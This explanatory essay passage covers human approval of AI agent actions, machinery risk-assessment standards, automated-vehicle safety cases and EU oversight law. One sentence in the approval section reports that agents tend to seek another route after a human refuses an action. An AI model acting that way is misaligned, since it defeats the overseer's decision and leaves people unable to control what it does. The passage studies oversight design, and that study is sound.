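It can be hard to notice when neither the owner nor the robot can judge the risk, because both may be confident. If each puts the chance of success at 95%, the two estimates may not be separate pieces of evidence. She may be thinking of the plates she has watched the robot carry, while its estimate comes from a log of the same plates. She can ask which past results each forecast is based on. If none of them involves an open container of liquid, the agreement is weak evidence that the robot will succeed with soup.

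### Does an approver add anything but blame?

One objection to human approval is that it gives a company someone to blame without making its machine safer. Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, describing the human monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to practise the skills that the responsibility requires.

The figures on approvals support the objection in some workplaces. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do serious damage. A supervisor who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop one or two. She will approve the other eight or nine, and an investigator will find her name on each approval. Her employer may also feel safer than it is and drop other precautions.

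Her sense of control isn't evidence against this, because Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least overreach. Extra checking can even do harm. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they had to check the computer as well as make the decisions themselves.

Despite these figures, some kinds of approval can lower the risk. The owner who shuts the door lowers it because she knows something the robot doesn't and can change the task. A supervisor can do the same if she knows something the machine doesn't, can see the likely consequences, has time to think, can refuse without penalty, and gets few enough requests to read each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that each request should show whether the action can be undone, so that she can focus on the actions that can't.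 It also warns that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, so her refusal has to cover the result as well as the command.

An employer can test whether its approvers add safety by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's research firm did. If a supervisor refuses 18 out of 20, her true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, but she is clearly stopping most of them. If she refuses only one or two, the employer should redesign her job or drop the approval step, and the people who designed the system should answer for its failures. The employer should limit the number of these tests, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if designers artificially make it fail more often to keep them alert.

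Approval can also have a purpose other than catching errors. When the owner accepts a possible stain on her carpet, she is making a choice that belongs to her, even if the robot's forecast was right. But she has accepted only the risk she knew about. If the robot asked "May I carry this to the table?" without mentioning that it had never carried a liquid, her "yes" doesn't make her responsible for what it left out.

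## Who must assess the risk under safety standards and law?

Safety standards and laws usually require the company that makes a machine to assess the risks before anyone uses it, so the robot's maker has to think about what could go wrong with the soup before the owner does. Sometimes an outside assessor must also check the company's judgement.

### The maker's risk assessment

ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, gives the general method for assessing risk from machinery. The current edition, ISO (2010), is under revision. Germany's standards body took comments on the latest draft, ISO (2026), until 14 September 2026. An earlier draft, ISO (2025), keeps the five steps of the 2010 edition. The table applies these steps to the home robot.

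| Step | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | Describes the intended use, foreseeable misuse, users and surroundings | The robot carries dishes indoors, but owners may ask it to carry soup, and children may be nearby |
| Identify hazards | Lists what could injure someone, both in normal use and after a malfunction | Hot liquid, a falling pan, a moving arm |
| Estimate the risk | Judges how severe each injury could be and how probable it is | A spill could burn a child badly |
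| Evaluate the risk | Decides whether it needs to be lower | It does |
| Reduce the risk | Changes the design, adds safeguards, then warns users about what remains | The robot carries liquids only in a closed container |

In the third step, the probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can avoid the harm. Suppose the robot spills soup on 2% of trips, a child is close by on 10% of trips, and a child close by can't get away half the time. If these are independent, the chance of a burn is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5, or one in 1,000 trips.

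A family that has soup twice a week could expect one burn in about ten years, and might never suspect a problem. A maker that has sold the robot to 100,000 such families should expect about 10,000 burns a year. This is one reason the maker should judge the risk, since it can see a pattern across many homes and change the design for all of them.

Designers often lack the data for such a calculation, and ISO accepts that many estimates can only be qualitative. It advises them to focus on reducing risks rather than estimating them very precisely. This suits new tasks, where a maker can see that a closed container would help without knowing whether the robot spills on 2% or 5% of trips.

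Designers must first try to remove the hazard, then add safeguards such as a sensor that stops the arm, and only then rely on instructions. A warning in the manual can't replace a design change that the maker could reasonably have made. Designers must also consider that measures depending on a user's training or skill are less reliable than proven technical ones. This fits the evidence that people supervise machines poorly.

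Under the draft, a lack of accidents is not a reason to presume that the risk is low. Designers may compare a machine with a similar one only if, among other criteria, the hazards, technical specifications and conditions of use are comparable. They must still assess the specific use. For example, a designer who compares a band saw for meat with one for wood must assess the risks of the different materials. By the same reasoning, a maker couldn't rely on the robot's record with plates to show that it can carry soup.

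However, the method covers only injuries to people. Designers can use the same steps to assess the risk of damage to property or pets, but a maker could follow the method fully without doing so, leaving the owner to judge whether the robot might damage her carpet.

### Dividing the work between maker and integrator

A company that makes industrial robot arms may not know whether a customer will use one to stack boxes or to weld. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, therefore divides the assessment in two. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the first part is for manufacturers and the second for system integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation.

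The first part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The manufacturer has to deal with the hazards of the arm itself, including misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The second part (ISO, 2025) covers the hazards of particular applications, such as welding or laser cutting, and misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee.

In a welding cell, the manufacturer knows how quickly the arm can stop, while the integrator knows where the torch points and how close the workers stand. If the arm needs half a second to stop and a worker can walk 80 centimetres in that time, a sensor 50 centimetres from the torch is too close, even if the arm and the sensor both work perfectly. Finding this fault requires knowledge from both companies.

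The integrator must also give the user a handbook that explains the intended use and the robot's range of motion. Some factories buy the parts and assemble the cell themselves. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that these factories take on the duties in the second part by doing the integration, whether they realise it or not. Under the ISO 12100 draft, a user who makes a safety-relevant modification can likewise count as a designer.

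ISO 10218 does not cover the home robot because it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The home robot also has no integrator. Its owner does part of an integrator's job when she decides what the robot carries and where people stand, but she usually doesn't have an integrator's training or information about the arm.

### Limiting a car to conditions assessed in advance

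Makers of automated vehicles face a similar difficulty. They can't foresee every journey, so they define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the automated driving system is designed to work. These conditions can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day.

The car then has to detect whether conditions are inside its domain, rather than forecast its success on each new journey. When conditions leave the domain, it has to hand over to a driver or bring itself to a safer state. A speed limit is easier to check than a condition such as "light rain", which the car has to estimate from its sensors.

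The limits should follow from what the maker can show about the car. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour, detects pedestrians 40 metres away, and needs half a second to react. On a dry road it brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

| Road | Braking rate | Distance to stop | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 17 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 39 m | 1 m |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 103 m | None |

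The maker should exclude icy roads and probably set a lower speed limit for wet ones. At 30 kilometres an hour on a wet road, the car would stop within 16 metres.

A domain can still contain far more situations than anyone could test. Ten conditions with three possible levels each give 59,049 combinations, not counting unexpected behavior by other road users. The maker therefore has to argue from tested situations to untested ones.

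### The safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a maker might claim that its car avoids pedestrians on wet roads. The argument would include the car's stopping distances, and the evidence would include measurements of its brakes and sensors. An assessor can then challenge a particular step, such as whether the sensors detect a person in dark clothes at 40 metres.

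Safety cases are central to new international rules that the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for on 24 June 2026. Makers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also have an audited system for managing safety, credible test methods, and a way to monitor their vehicles on the road. The rules rely more on these duties than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a co-chair of the drafting group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

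UNECE prepared two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting such rules and can give notice that it won't. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, most of which have an authority that approves each type of vehicle before sale.

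Regulation No. 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

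Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs lets makers choose how to define the "competent and careful" human driver used for comparison, as long as they explain their choice. It does not presume that any one approach is better. Suppose all drivers average four crashes per million kilometres, while sober, attentive drivers average two. A system with three would be safer than the first group but more dangerous than the second. An assessor therefore has to examine the choice of comparison as carefully as the crash figures.

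Outside assessors can run only a few tests of their own to confirm the maker's claims. If 10 of the 1,000 scenarios in a safety case would go wrong, 20 tests chosen at random have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let assessors choose scenarios based on the car's design domain, its description and the maker's safety claims. They could then test weak points in the argument, such as the one-metre margin on wet roads.

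Some of these tests may be simulations, which can't reveal hazards missing from their models. An amendment proposed in June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have makers document each simulation tool's scope and limits. The EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, include criteria for assessing virtual test results.

Monitoring after sale can correct a mistaken judgement of risk. A European Commission presentation described in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports a test of possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. Such measures could show that a fleet drives too close to other cars before it has had enough crashes to judge it by. But they require vehicles that are already on the road, so they cannot inform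 the initial decision to allow those vehicles there.

A safety case is also harder to write for a car in which one large neural network turns camera images into driving decisions. In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether such "end-to-end" systems need requirements of their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include the difficulty of seeing how these systems make decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. The same problem arises with robots that learn a whole task.

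### Machines that keep learning

An assessment made before sale can go out of date if the machine's behaviour changes afterwards. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals with this directly. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale and that could arise as its behaviour evolves in the way the maker intends. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must be able to record data on them, and the records must be kept for a year.

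For most machines, the maker can do the assessment itself. But if a system with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function, the maker must involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. If the home robot used such a system to detect people and stop its arm, the maker would need an outside assessment of that system. The maker wouldn't need one just because the robot learned a better way to stack plates, if a fixed program stopped the arm.

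The word "self-evolving" clearly fits a system that keeps learning in people's homes. It less clearly fits a network that the maker trained once and then froze, although a frozen network can also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The limit on tasks is the most useful of these rules when a robot tries something for the first time. A robot that has taught itself to carry bowls is not allowed to decide on its own to carry pans of soup if its defined task excludes open liquids. The rule works only if someone has defined the task clearly, which is hard for a robot that accepts any spoken request.

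### What the law expects of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems more generally, including software that doesn't control a machine. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker must build them into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out.

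The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Under Article 14, the maker is therefore responsible for designing oversight that a person can carry out. An approval request that omits an action's consequences would be hard to reconcile with that duty. So would a stop button that freezes a robot while it is holding a pan of hot soup, because the robot would not be in a safe state.

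The requirement on automation bias may achieve less than the others, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A warning didn't stop programmers from missing hidden faults in an AI agent's code. To reduce the bias, a maker could let overseers practise on cases with known errors and show them how many they missed.

These duties don't apply yet. In 2026, an EU amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products.

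### Tasks the maker never listed

All these rules depend on someone being able to describe the machine's use before it goes on sale. That is reasonable for a welding cell, which may make the same car door for years. But a general-purpose home robot that can do 10 things with 200 objects in 50 places has 100,000 possible tasks. At an hour per task, one engineer would need about 50 years to assess them, and each new object the owner bought would add more.

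A maker that follows the ISO standard has to consider the risk of its robot carrying soup, even if the manual says the robot is only for plates, cups and laundry, because carrying soup is reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines this as use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It is easy to predict that someone who owns a robot that carries dishes will ask it to carry soup.

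Assessing hazards that many tasks share would be more practical. Heat, weight, speed, sharp edges and open liquids account for much of the harm a home robot could do. The maker could limit the robot's speed whenever it carries anything heavy, and program it to refuse open containers until someone has tested it with them. These limits would still apply when the robot is given a new pan, so the pan would not need its own assessment.

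The maker's rules can't cover everything, because some tasks are dangerous for reasons that have nothing to do with the object being moved. If a robot puts a chair beside an open window, a toddler can climb on it and fall out, even though the chair is light, cool and blunt and the robot may have moved it slowly and perfectly. The maker could add a rule about windows, but only after thinking of this case or hearing of an accident.

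Strict limits also make the robot less useful, and users may look for ways around them. ISO tells designers to consider whether people will have a reason to defeat a safety measure, for example because it slows them down or prevents a task. If the robot refuses every open container, an owner who wants her soup carried might lay loose foil over the pan, and the robot's camera may then register the pan as closed.

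### Outside assessors for AI agents

AI agents are even more general than home robots, and outside assessors are still working out how to measure what they can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to 50%. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. People can use this figure to compare agents, but a supervisor who needs a 98% success rate can't use it to decide which tasks to hand over. The length of a task also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do, since deleting a company's customer records takes seconds.

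METR also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable agents reliably. In 2026, only 5 of its 228 test tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers results above that length unreliable. Even an agent that completed all five could plausibly fail up to 45% of similar tasks. Long tasks are slow to produce because someone has to design each one and measure how long it takes a person.

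An assessor who sees only the finished product may also come too late, because a company can use a powerful agent internally for months before releasing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside the company could examine an agent earlier and see failures that the company might not publish.

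These promises are voluntary. A vehicle approval authority can refuse to approve a car, but an evaluator given access by a company may only be able to object. How useful the arrangement is will depend on what the evaluators may see, whether they can publish their findings without the company's consent, and who can stop a release if they find a serious problem.

Even an evaluator with full access would assess the agent before its users gave it their own work, so she couldn't know local facts such as the accountants' year-end deadline.
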